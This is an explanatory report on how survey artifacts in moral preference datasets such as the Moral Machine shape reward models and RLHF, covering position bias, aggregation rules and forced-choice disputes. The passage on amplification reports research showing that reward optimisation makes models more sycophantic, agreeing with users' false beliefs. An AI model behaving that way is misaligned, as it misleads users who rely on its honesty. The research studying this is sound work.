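# How survey design artifacts in large moral preference datasets carry over into trained models

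## What is a moral preference dataset, and how does a model learn from one?

A moral preference dataset is a collection of many people's answers to moral questions, used to train or evaluate AI models. The questions may ask whom a driverless car should spare, which patient should receive a kidney, or how harmful a request to a chatbot is. The survey instrument is everything used to present the questions and record the answers, including the wording, response options, order, pictures, and screen layout. Some patterns in the answers reflect what people value, while others, called survey artifacts, come from the instrument or from who happened to take part. A model trained on the answers can learn the artifacts as well as the values.

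### How the Moral Machine gathered its answers

The best-known dataset of this kind comes from the Moral Machine, a website that a group based mainly at the MIT Media Lab opened in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) gives this example. The brakes of a driverless car fail. If the car stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills its three passengers: a man, a woman and a boy. The respondent sees the question "What should the self-driving car do?" and a picture of each outcome, then clicks on one picture. A button brings up a written description. Respondents cannot declare a tie or decline to answer. This format is called forced choice, and researchers dispute its effect on the results.

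A full session has 13 dilemmas. Two dilemmas test each of six dimensions (species, social status, gender, age, physical fitness and number), and one is completely random. Each side has one to five characters drawn from a set of twenty, which includes a pregnant woman, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. The site builds the two sides to isolate the dimension being tested. In a gender dilemma, each woman on one side is matched with her male counterpart on the other, such as a female doctor with a male doctor. In a number dilemma, both sides start with the same group, and one side then gets extra characters.

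The site also randomises three attributes of the situation. The first is which of the two groups dies if the car does nothing. The second is the position of the groups: passengers against pedestrians, pedestrians against passengers, or pedestrians against pedestrians. The third is the crossing signals, which may be absent or may make a group's crossing legal or illegal. Awad and colleagues count 1,421,927 distinct contrasts across the six dimensions, and 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 versions of each bring the total to about 26 million. More than four-fifths of the contrasts concern the number of lives, because there are so many ways to add characters to a group, but the quota of two per dimension keeps them from crowding out the rest. The site also shuffles the order of the dilemmas and randomly swaps the two pictures between left and right.

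By the time of publication, the site had collected 39.61 million decisions in ten languages from 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. These people chose to visit the site, which affects whom their answers represent.

### From decisions to the AMCE

There are 26 million possible dilemmas, so hardly any two respondents see the same one, and counting votes on a single dilemma would be useless. Awad and colleagues therefore used conjoint analysis, in which people choose between options whose attributes vary at random. Because the randomisation balances everything else, the difference between how often people choose options with an attribute and options without it measures that attribute's influence.

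The usual summary is the average marginal component effect, or AMCE: the change in the probability of being chosen when one attribute changes, averaged over the others. For age it is

$$\text{AMCE}_{\text{age}} = \sum_{r} p(r)\,\big[P(\text{spared} \mid \text{young}, r) - P(\text{spared} \mid \text{elderly}, r)\big]$$

where *r* is one combination of the other attributes (say, pedestrians, no signals, car stays on course) and *p(r)* is the weight that combination gets in the average. Somebody has to choose those weights. The site showed dilemmas without crossing signals more often than dilemmas with them, for instance, so the analysts re-weighted the answers to give each legal situation an equal say. The calculation itself is modest, a linear regression of "spared or not" on the attribute.

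The method assumes that a respondent's answer to a dilemma doesn't depend on earlier dilemmas or on which side of the screen each outcome appears, and that the attributes vary at random. Awad and colleagues say that their design guarantees the randomisation and lets them partly test the other two assumptions.

The AMCE for age is 0.49, which means respondents spared the younger group 49 percentage points more often than the older group. It does not mean that 49% of people prefer to save the younger group. Exactly one side survives in an age dilemma, so if respondents spare the younger side with probability *p*, they spare the older side with probability 1 − *p*. Setting *p* − (1 − *p*) = 0.49 gives *p* = 0.745, so respondents spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time and the older group about 25.5%. Adults can be in either group, because the site also pairs children with adults and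 adults with the elderly.

The nine attributes, from the strongest effect to the weakest, are these:

| Rank | Respondents favoured | How the site set up the contrast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Humans over pets | Equal numbers of each |
| 2 | More characters over fewer | The same group, plus extra characters on one side |
| 3 | The young over the elderly | Each character faces an older one of the same gender |
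| 4 | Lawful over unlawful pedestrians | Opposite crossing signals for two groups of pedestrians |
| 5 | Higher over lower status | Main analysis: executives against homeless people |
| 6 | The fit over the large | Athletes, average adults and large adults, matched by gender |
| 7 | Females over males | Each female character faces her male counterpart |
| 8 | Pedestrians over passengers | One group in the car, the other on the crossing |
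| 9 | Inaction over swerving | Which group dies if the car does nothing |

The last of these has an AMCE of only 0.06, and Awad and colleagues thought that both this preference and the one for pedestrians were too weak to matter much for policy. They proposed the top three as building blocks for a discussion of machine ethics, but warned policymakers not to treat the data as the final word. One of the three conflicts with a German ethics commission's 2017 declaration that cars must not weigh personal features such as age.

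The size of an AMCE also depends on which groups the dilemmas compare. The main analysis covers only dilemmas between contrasting groups, such as younger against older or males against females. Awad and colleagues expected that adding dilemmas between similar groups, with equal weight, would halve the effects of five of the six character attributes (number is the exception). For age, a young group that faces another young group survives half the time, so the overall survival rate for the young would drop to the mean of 74.5% and 50%, about 62%. The rate for the old would rise to about 38%, and the AMCE would fall to roughly 0.25 without any change in respondents' preferences.

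### The Bradley-Terry model

An AMCE describes past choices. To predict new ones, researchers usually fit a model that gives every option a number, its utility, and turns differences in utility into probabilities. The most common is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the log-odds of choosing A over B equal the difference between their utilities:

$$\log\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = u_A - u_B, \qquad\text{or}\qquad P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_A-u_B)}}$$

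Equal utilities give each option a 50% chance of being chosen. The age result, taken by itself, has odds of 74.5 to 25.5, or about 2.9 to 1, which corresponds to a utility difference of about 1.07. In most applications, the utility of an option is a weighted sum of its features, such as the number of children and the number of doctors. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. The fitted model can then predict the choice between any pair of options, including pairs that no respondent saw.

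A 74.5% share could mean that about three-quarters of people always spare the young, or that everyone does so about three-quarters of the time. A single model fitted to everyone's answers gives the same utilities in both cases.

### Reward models and RLHF

Language models learn from preferences through the same formula. Annotators, who are respondents recruited to label or rate data for a model, compare two replies to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to score replies so that the ones annotators chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. The score serves as the utility in the Bradley-Terry model. A neural network computes it directly from the text, so no one specifies the features or their weights by hand.

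The next step uses the reward model to train the language model. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system improves by trial and error against a reward that its designer has specified. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes how hard it is to specify such a reward for complex tasks. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model's learned score instead. The language model produces a reply, the reward model scores it, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Some newer methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, skip the separate reward model and train on the comparisons directly, but they keep the Bradley-Terry assumption.

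Standard RLHF pools the comparisons without regard to who made them. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a simplified case in which each person's utility is a weighted sum of fixed features and the system meets the same mix of questions in use as in training. The paper proves that the trained model then has the same average effect on people's welfare as a lottery that picks an annotator at random for each question and copies that person's choice. In this setting, the only thing that matters about the training data is the share of annotators who chose each answer.

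### Models built on Moral Machine answers

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) were the first to turn the Moral Machine's answers into a decision-making system, in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. They had 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, and they fitted a separate Thurstone-Mosteller model to each person. This model is a close relative of Bradley-Terry that uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one. Each person's model had 23 weights: one for each of the twenty characters, and one each for their total number, for being a passenger or a pedestrian, and for the legality of the crossing. They then averaged the 1.3 million sets of weights into one. For each new dilemma, the system picks the option with the highest average utility. They also proved that a wide class of voting rules would accept that option as a winner.

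In the headline result, the averaged model agreed with a simulated vote among the fitted individual models in 98.2% of two-option dilemmas. This shows that averaging loses little, but it does not measure how well the system matches real people's answers. There is reason to doubt that it matches them well, since each person supplied only about 14 comparisons. In the same work's tests on artificial data, accuracy was 84.3% with 30 comparisons per person and 92.4% with 100.

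*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) addresses this shortage in two ways. First, it breaks the characters down into more abstract features, so that a female doctor counts as "female" and "doctor", and an answer about her also carries information about other women and other doctors. The utility of an outcome is a weighted sum of these features, and the chance of choosing it follows the Bradley-Terry formula. Second, the model is hierarchical. Each person's weights come from a bell curve centred on the average of that person's group, such as a country, and the model estimates the group average and the individual weights together. A person who has answered very little gets weights close to the group average, and as they answer more, the estimate depends more on their own answers. One illustration used 99 Danish respondents and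 their 1,287 answers.

Kim and colleagues tested their model on data from 10,000 respondents who had each given 13 answers. They drew samples of 4 to 128 people, trained the model on each person's first eight answers, and used it to predict the other five. Accuracy rose as the sample grew. A rival model that treated each respondent separately did not improve, because it could not use other people's answers. Respondents also took longest over the dilemmas where the model predicted a nearly 50% chance of either choice, which Kim and colleagues interpreted as a sign of indifference between the two outcomes.

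The data are still in use. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) fitted one Bradley-Terry model to each country's pooled answers. They left out countries with fewer than 1,000 complete scenarios and countries whose model predicted fewer than half of its training answers correctly. Each of the remaining 137 countries counted as one "voter" with 24 moral weights, however many of its people had visited the website. The researchers then ran 60 simulated elections, in which these voters judged randomly generated policies for driverless cars, to compare rules for deciding which policies a society should consent to.

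Other researchers use the Moral Machine to evaluate models. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) gave each language model up to 10,000 generated dilemmas, computed nine AMCEs from its answers, and measured alignment as the straight-line distance between those and the nine human AMCEs. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) uses the AMCEs of individual countries, and *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) lists other evaluations, including one that covered more than 100 languages. Under a distance measure like the one in *Scaling Laws*, a model scores best by matching every human AMCE exactly, including any part of it that the survey design produced.

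The Moral Machine dataset has so far had its influence through research, and nothing in this literature shows its weights being used to steer a car on a public road. Noothigattu and colleagues called their implementation a proof of concept, meant only for cases where every technical solution and every legal rule had failed. The later studies work with simulated elections and written dilemmas.

### Other datasets

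Kidney allocation is the other classic subject. Freedman and colleagues asked 289 online workers to choose between patients drawn from eight profiles, which differed in age, drinking habits and general health. They used the answers to break ties between equally good ways of matching donors with patients. Noothigattu and colleagues objected to how they interpreted the weights derived from those answers. If people favour a young patient over an old one nine times in ten, that does not mean society values the young patient nine times as much. The objection applies to any utilities derived from choice frequencies. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) later compared language models with the same 289 people and found that the people tended to put age first, while many of the models put lower alcohol consumption first.

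A weighted sum may be the wrong model for such judgments anyway. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people about kidney decisions. Half of the participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules, such as counting a feature only beyond a certain point.

Two datasets concern chatbots. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) surveys 1,500 people about their backgrounds and how they want language models to behave, and links their answers to the ratings they gave models' replies in conversation. It includes samples that mirror the British and American censuses. *PluriHarms* (2026) contains 15,000 ratings of how harmful 150 prompts are, from 100 annotators, all in the United States, and keeps their disagreements rather than reducing them to a single verdict. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction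 for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) uses PluriHarms to train models that predict, from a person's profile, how harmful that person will find a prompt.

### Values, random errors and artifacts

In this report, a value is something that members of the target population care about and would still care about if the question were asked differently. Random error comes from slips with no consistent direction, such as misclicks, guesses or inattention. A survey artifact is a pattern in the answers that comes from the survey instrument or the sampling rather than from the target population's values.

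More data reduces only random error. The standard error of the age effect in the Moral Machine, a measure of how far chance alone could have moved it, is 0.0008. If some feature of the screen had shifted the effect by 0.05, the shift would be about sixty times the standard error. It would look like a firm finding, and another 40 million answers from the same screen would make it look firmer. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledged that some visitors may have answered carelessly, but expected much of the resulting noise to cancel out once they combined the models. That is mostly right for random error, although random clicks also pull every share towards 50%, which shrinks the preferences without changing their order. If one answer in ten were random, a true split of 77 to 23 between young and old would show up as about 74 to 26.

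The survey design determines whether a habit among respondents causes random error or an artifact. Suppose some respondents tend to click the left-hand picture. The Moral Machine swaps the pictures at random, so these respondents would spare young and old groups equally often, and their habit would act as random error. If the young group were always on the left, the same habit would add to the measured preference for the young, and no analysis of the answers could remove the effect.

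Randomisation gives this protection only for the features that vary. Everyone who used the Moral Machine saw stylised figures whose age, status and deaths were certain, and answered the same question about what the car should do. The answers therefore do not show how people would have responded to a different presentation, which leaves some results open to two readings. For example, the small preference for inaction may express a conviction that doing harm is worse than allowing it, or just a reluctance to pick the option that changes something. To separate the two, researchers need a split-ballot experiment, which randomly assigns respondents to different versions of a question and compares their answers.

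## How does a flaw in a survey get into a model?

A model trained on survey answers learns how often people give each answer to a question as that survey presents it. Training adjusts the model until its predictions match the recorded answers, regardless of why people gave them. If 70% of respondents pick A, a model that predicts 70% fits the data perfectly, whether people picked A out of conviction or because it had the more flattering picture.

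In the Bradley-Terry model, the recorded log-odds of choosing A over B are then a sum of two parts:

$$\log\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = \underbrace{(u_A - u_B)}_{\text{value}} + \underbrace{b}_{\text{instrument}}$$

Survey answers show only the combined effect of the respondents' values and the survey itself. Every way of dividing that effect between the two predicts the answers equally well, so finding the right division depends on the survey's design or an assumption about the respondents. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe an annotator who picks A over B in 75% of contexts. This may be a weak but real preference, which they think is reasonable to train on. But the choice may also depend on the wording or order of the options, and the usual choice models do not separate these cases.

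### A worked example: a bonus for the left-hand option

Suppose that people value A above B by 0.5, so 62% of them would choose A if nothing else influenced them. Suppose also that whichever option appears on the left gets a bonus of 1. The log-odds of choosing A are then 0.5 + 1 when A is on the left and 0.5 − 1 when it is on the right. What the model learns depends on how the survey places the options:

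| Placement of the options | Share choosing A | Gap the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| A always on the left | 82% | 1.50 |
| A always on the right | 38% | −0.50 |
| Random sides, model ignores side | 60% | 0.40 |
| Random sides, model includes side | 82% on the left, 38% on the right | 0.50 |

If A always appears on the left, the model learns a gap three times the true one, and if A always appears on the right, it learns that people prefer B. Nobody could detect either error from the answers. For example, a true gap of 1.5 with no side preference would also produce 82%.

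Random placement gets the order right but understates the gap by about a fifth, because the logistic curve flattens towards its ends. Being on the left raises A from 62% to 82%, a gain of 20 points, while being on the right lowers it to 38%, a loss of 24. The average is therefore a little under 60%, which gives log-odds of 0.40 instead of the true 0.5. Including the side as a variable corrects this. The model then fits two log-odds, 1.5 for the left and −0.5 for the right. Half their sum is the true gap, 0.5, and half their difference is the bonus, 1.

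Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, derived the size of the shrinkage. When the options are close in value, random placement multiplies the learned gap by roughly

$$1 - D^2, \qquad D = \tanh(b/2)$$

where *b* is the bonus and *D* is the share who pick the left-hand option minus the share who pick the right-hand one when both are equally good. A bonus of 1 gives a factor of 0.79. A bonus of 0.2 gives 0.99 and a bonus of 2 gives 0.42, so a slight side preference costs almost nothing and a strong one wipes out most of the signal. This fits a result in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), where the order was random and the position effect small: changing the position term hardly moved the scores.

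The gaps shrink by different factors, which matters because it changes their relative sizes. With a bonus of 1, a true gap of 3 comes out as 2.61, a loss of 13%, while the small gap lost 21%. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows that choices averaged over both orders generally do not fit any single set of Bradley-Terry scores. The shrinkage also varies by respondent, so two groups with the same values will seem to differ in how much they care if one has a stronger side habit.

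Liu and colleagues measured this shrinkage in language models that judge other models' replies, where the algebra is the same as for people. They estimated each judge's sensitivity, meaning how strongly it responds to a difference in quality, with and without a position term. Adding the term raised the estimate for Llama-4-Scout from 0.36 to 0.67. Across 15 judges, the shrinkage from omitting the term closely followed the formula.

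Unbalanced placement also happens in practice. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that the judges in data from MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark, favoured the second reply, and that claude-v1's replies came second far more often than first. When Liu and colleagues added a position term to their own MT-Bench analysis, GPT-4 replaced claude-v1 at the top, matching the ranking from human votes.

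To estimate a position effect, researchers need comparisons that vary in the right way and a record of how they varied. Cai and colleagues prove that showing one pair in both orders is enough in principle, as long as a chain of comparisons links all the options. A loop of three options can also be enough, even if no pair is shown in both orders. Suppose A, B and C have utilities 1, 0.5 and 0, and the option that comes first alphabetically is always on the left. The recorded log-odds are 1.5 for A over B, 1.5 for B over C, and 2 for A over C. Without a position effect, the first two would add up to the third. They add up to 3 instead, and the extra 1 is the bonus for being on the left. The correction dates from the 1970s and is easy to apply. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a dataset of human preferences about advertising in chatbot replies, uses a model with a term for presentation order.

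### Why more data does not help

The expected squared error of an estimate has two parts:

$$E\big[(\text{estimate} - \text{truth})^2\big] = \text{bias}^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Here *n* is the number of independent answers and *σ²* is the variance of a single answer. Only the second term shrinks as *n* grows. Four times as many answers would halve the Moral Machine's standard error of 0.0008 for age, but would not change a shift of 0.05 caused by the screen.

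For a preference as strong as the one for the young, about 300 independent answers give a standard error of 0.05. Three hundred answers from a neutral survey would therefore be about as accurate as any number of answers from a survey with a bias of 0.05.

The usual test of a trained model doesn't reveal the problem either. Researchers hold back some of the answers and compare the model's predictions with them, but these answers come from the same screen as the rest. In the example with A always on the left, a model that reflected the true gap would predict that 62% of respondents choose A, when 82% do. It would score worse than the model that had learned the wrong gap.

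*Accounting for Bias* concludes that more comparisons under the same protocol would not remove the distortions it found in MT-Bench. The French government website compar:IA, where visitors compare replies from two unnamed chatbots, had gathered more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, still call their site's rankings only indicative, because they depend on which prompts people enter and who chooses to visit.

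### What a model learns when respondents differ

A researcher can record which side an option was on, but many other influences on the answers are missing from the model's input, such as who the respondent is, how they understood the question, and which of two instructions they were following. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call any such influence hidden context. They proved that a Bradley-Terry model that pools answers across hidden context ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average probability of beating another option in the set. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can give each option any score.

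*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that, at the best fit, the model's scores put the options in the same order as their recorded win rates. At that fit, the average win rate the model predicts for each option equals the recorded one, and a higher score always brings a higher predicted win rate.

Suppose a survey compares three rules for allocating kidneys: youngest patient first, longest wait first, and a lottery. Sixty percent of respondents rank the rules in that order. The other 40% rank the longest-wait rule highest, then the lottery, then the youngest-patient rule.

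| Rule | Against youngest first | Against longest wait | Against lottery | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youngest first | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| Longest wait | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| Lottery | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

The model ranks "longest wait" highest, although a majority of respondents rank "youngest first" above everything else. Its fitted scores predict that 58% of people would choose "longest wait" over "youngest first", but the survey recorded 40%. If the survey had left out the lottery, the model would have learned the opposite order from the same people.

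The Borda winner is defensible here because nobody ranks the longest wait last. Halpern and colleagues describe the rule as favouring broadly acceptable options over divisive ones. But the survey's designers did not choose this rule, and they may not realise that the list of options affects the result. If a set of chatbot replies contains several paraphrases of one answer, the extra copies can also change the scores of the other replies.

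Choices also don't show how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-advice chatbot whose users say whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of the users have high incomes and find the information a slight nuisance, the model learns to omit it, even though it may determine whether some of the others can afford college. They prove that no method can always recover average utility from such comparisons, however many there are. The model's ranking matches average utility if the influences missing from the data vary independently and in the same way for every option. Respondents' ordinary slips nearly meet this condition, but an artifact that favours particular options does not.

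Later work shows how much the outcome depends on technical choices. In *Differential Voting* (2026), An, Nakshbandi and Du get models to follow other voting rules by changing the loss function, the formula that penalises wrong predictions. Many developers reduce each comparison to its majority verdict before training, and Halpern and colleagues note that this produces the Copeland rule, which counts how many rivals an option beats by majority. Under that rule, "youngest first" would win in the kidney example. Halpern and colleagues also report a proof that a model restricted to a weighted sum of features, like those fitted to the Moral Machine, can rank one option below another even when every respondent prefers the first.

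Sometimes no set of scores can represent the majority's choices, because one majority may prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A, even if each person's preferences are consistent. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that such cycles become almost certain as the number of annotators grows.

Asking each person for more than one comparison helps distinguish an indifferent population from one split evenly between strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough under certain conditions on how preferences are structured.

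### How optimisation magnifies a small lean

A model that only predicts answers reproduces an artifact at its original size, but a system that acts on those predictions can enlarge it. If 60% of respondents choose A, a system that always takes the higher-scoring option chooses A every time, turning a 60–40 split into 100–0. The decision system that Noothigattu and colleagues built from Moral Machine answers works this way. The Moral Machine's effect of 0.06 for inaction corresponds to a 53–47 split. Such a system would therefore always stay on course when the outcomes were otherwise equal, even if the preference for inaction were only an artifact.

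RLHF is less extreme, because it usually penalises the language model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derived what the best possible policy does under this penalty when there are two replies and a share *p* of people prefer A:

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

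Here *π* is the probability that the trained model gives a reply, *π*<sub>ref</sub> is the probability before training, and *β* is the strength of the penalty. Slocum and colleagues put typical values of *β* between 0.01 and 0.1. If *β* is 0.1 and the original model was equally likely to give either reply, the trained model's odds of giving one reply over the other are the respondents' odds raised to the tenth power. A 60–40 split among respondents becomes 98.3% to 1.7% in the model, and an 80–20 split becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001%.

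Artifacts therefore distort the trained model's answers most where opinion is nearly even. If an artifact lowers the recorded share of people who prefer A from 80% to 75%, the model still gives A almost every time. But if 48% of people prefer A and the survey records 52%, then at a *β* of 0.1 the model gives A 69% of the time instead of 31%. At a *β* of 0.01, it gives A 99.97% of the time instead of 0.03%.

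The same magnification helps against random error. If people agree about which reply is better but often slip, always following the majority removes the slips. Slocum and colleagues' method can instead keep the model's replies in proportion to people's preferences, which also preserves the slips. They offer this as one possible reason why the method lost quality when they pushed it too far in that direction. Annotators disagreed 37% of the time in the dataset they used, and much of this may be noise.

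The replies that the original model tends to give also affect the result of training. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes "preference collapse", in which training may fail to make a reply more common, no matter how many people prefer it, if the original model almost never gives it. Experiments with the language models Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B showed this effect.

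These formulas describe ideal training, which real systems only approximate, but Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) tested the direction of the effect in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. Their theory predicts that optimisation makes a behaviour more common when the original model's replies that show it tend to earn higher rewards. They took a set of questions that each contained a user's mistake, generated 64 replies per question that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on 30 to 40% of the questions. They then had a language model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Drawing more replies made the kept reply more sycophantic on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and more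 truthful on the others.

### Can a better model of the respondent absorb the errors?

Some researchers think the crude assumption about people is at fault, and that a model with a realistic account of human error could find people's underlying values. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) is an early attempt. It jointly infers a person's preferences, false beliefs and inconsistency over time from their movements in a simple grid world. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that assuming the wrong kind of irrationality harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did.

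*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives this view its best theoretical support. It proves that the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the gap between how people behave and how the model assumes they behave. A somewhat more accurate model of people therefore guarantees a tighter limit on the error. The proof requires, roughly, that raising the reward for an action never makes people less inclined to take it. Without this condition, tiny biases in exactly the wrong places can cause arbitrarily large errors, though Hong and colleagues consider such cases contrived. Their experiments, which included people playing a moon-landing game, supported the optimistic result.

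The guarantee covers the learned reward but not the behaviour of a system that uses it. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that some environments amplify small differences between the learned and the true reward, and a near-even split under strong optimisation is one such case.

One extra term could remove the left-hand bonus because the analyst knew what form the bias took and the side varied independently of the options. This doesn't work for a bias tied to an option's content, which appears every time the option does. Suppose the Moral Machine's drawing of an elderly man made him look frail, and respondents sympathized with him less as a result. He would look frail in every dilemma, and no number of comparisons would separate the effect of the drawing from the effect of his age. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) proves in general that comparisons can identify a position effect, but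 not how much of an option's apparent quality is real and how much comes from a bias towards its visible features. Correcting for a bias that does not exist can also make a model less accurate. With a simulated unbiased judge, the corrected model found 79% of the best items, while the uncorrected model found 86%.

A model that gives each reply a range of possible scores, instead of a single one, may still help detect that information is missing. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained such models on a dataset in which some annotators had picked the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. In one version of the method, the text of the replies explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when they combined the two without labeling which was which. The drop shows that the annotators' choices depended on context the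 model didn't have, but not whether that context was a difference in values or in instructions.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) treats behaviour as the product of a person's goals and their way of pursuing them, and proves that any goals fit any behaviour if the way of pursuing them is odd enough. Someone who always spares the young may value the young and choose well, value the old and choose as badly as possible, or value neither and follow a habit. Preferring the simplest explanation does not settle the matter, because the second explanation is about as simple as the first. Choosing between them requires an assumption about what counts as a mistake, such as that the side of the screen or the style of a drawing should not affect who is spared. Split-ballot experiments can then measure how much these features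 do affect the choice.

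## What happens when people must choose one of two options?

The Moral Machine gave respondents no way to say that a car should ignore age or gender. Bigman and Gray (2020) suspected that some of its results came from this missing option, and tested this with a split-ballot experiment in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*.

### Bigman and Gray's experiment

The two psychologists recruited about 3,000 people online in the United States and Britain, roughly matched to each country's population by age, gender and ethnicity. Participants answered eight questions about how to program self-driving cars, each on a single attribute, rather than judging pictures of crashes. One group of 1,129 people chose between two answers, such as killing men to save women or killing women to save men. Another group of 1,223 could also choose to treat the lives of men and women equally.

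Among people given only two answers, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% of those who could also choose equal treatment did so. On age, 96.1% of the first group saved children over elderly people, while in the second group 77.3% chose equal treatment, 22.2% saved the children and 0.5% saved the elderly. Equal treatment was the second group's most popular answer to every question except the one about the number of lives, where 60.0% wanted the car to save more people and 39.7% chose equal treatment.

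These figures exclude 647 people, more than a fifth of the sample, who failed at least one of three attention checks. Bigman and Gray had registered the exclusion rule in advance, but losing so many people makes the sample less representative. The exclusions can't explain the gender result, however. Even if all 647 had been in the group offered three answers and had wanted the car to favour one gender, 64% of that group would still have chosen equal treatment.

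In a further study, 993 Americans chose which of two self-driving cars to allow on the road. One car considered only features of the situation, such as how many people were in danger and whether it would have to swerve. The other also considered personal features such as age, gender and status. Participants chose the car that ignored personal features in 89.9% of the choices. But this was also a forced choice, and it bundled the personal features together, so participants who wanted cars to spare children but not to rank people by status could not express that preference.

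Bigman and Gray also imagine a version of the Moral Machine that makes people choose between black and white pedestrians. The totals might reveal a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants cars that discriminate by race.

### What a model learns from a hidden tie

A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the two-answer group would turn 87.7% into a utility gap of

$$\log\frac{0.877}{0.123} \approx 1.96$$

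in favour of women. A system that always takes the higher-scoring option would then save the woman every time, although nearly everyone who could ask for no distinction did so.

Bigman and Gray assigned people to the groups at random, so their results can show how supporters of equal treatment answer when they can't choose it. At most 2.1% of people favour women when equality is on offer. The other 85.6 points of the 87.7% must therefore come from the 97.9% who would have chosen equality, so about seven in eight of them save the women when they have to pick. This shared tendency produces the learned gap. If they had picked at random, the gap would have been close to zero and the missing option would have done little harm.

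In the Bradley-Terry model, the more respondents agree on an option, the further apart the two options' utilities are. But even a very slight preference produces near-unanimous answers if almost everyone shares it and nothing else distinguishes the options. The Moral Machine's own gender effect may be so much smaller because its dilemmas also vary the situation, which gives respondents other grounds for choosing. Its average marginal component effect (AMCE) for gender is 0.12, equivalent to a 56–44 split and a utility gap of about 0.24.

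### The dispute over the third answer

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Awad, Dsouza and other Moral Machine researchers agree that respondents could not state a preference for equality, but argue that they could still express one through their choices. Every dilemma involves at least two attributes, so people who thought age should not count could have decided on other grounds. If millions had done so, the age effect would have disappeared.

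The arithmetic is correct, but a respondent would have to think of a policy and stick to it for 13 dilemmas, which is a lot to expect. The simplest such policy is to let the car stay on course every time. If a fifth of respondents had followed it and the rest had been neutral about swerving, the effect for inaction would have been 0.20, but it was 0.06.

Their stronger objection is that the word "kill" appears in the first two answers but not the third, which makes equal treatment sound harmless. Awad and colleagues point out that the third answer could just as accurately be described as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, add that some participants may have thought nobody would die.

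Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this. In their second study, 843 Americans could choose a car that decides "who to kill and who to save without considering" the attribute in question. Equal treatment remained the most popular answer for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). But on lawfulness, 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. Awad and colleagues calculated that support for equal treatment was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than before on half of the questions. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording, because the earlier participants came from two countries and were recruited through a different platform.

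In the newest follow-up, *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) make the third answer even more concrete. They argue that "equally" specifies only what a car should ignore, and that the car still needs a rule for deciding. They gave 102 people nine dilemmas in which the third answer was always a definite rule: take no action, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim.

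| Share choosing the neutral answer | "Treat equally" | Decide who to kill without considering the attribute | Follow a stated neutral rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men or women | 97.9% | 92.6% | 89.5% |
| Children or elderly people | 77.3% | 61.1% | 41.2% |
| More or fewer people | 39.7% | 17.9% | not asked |

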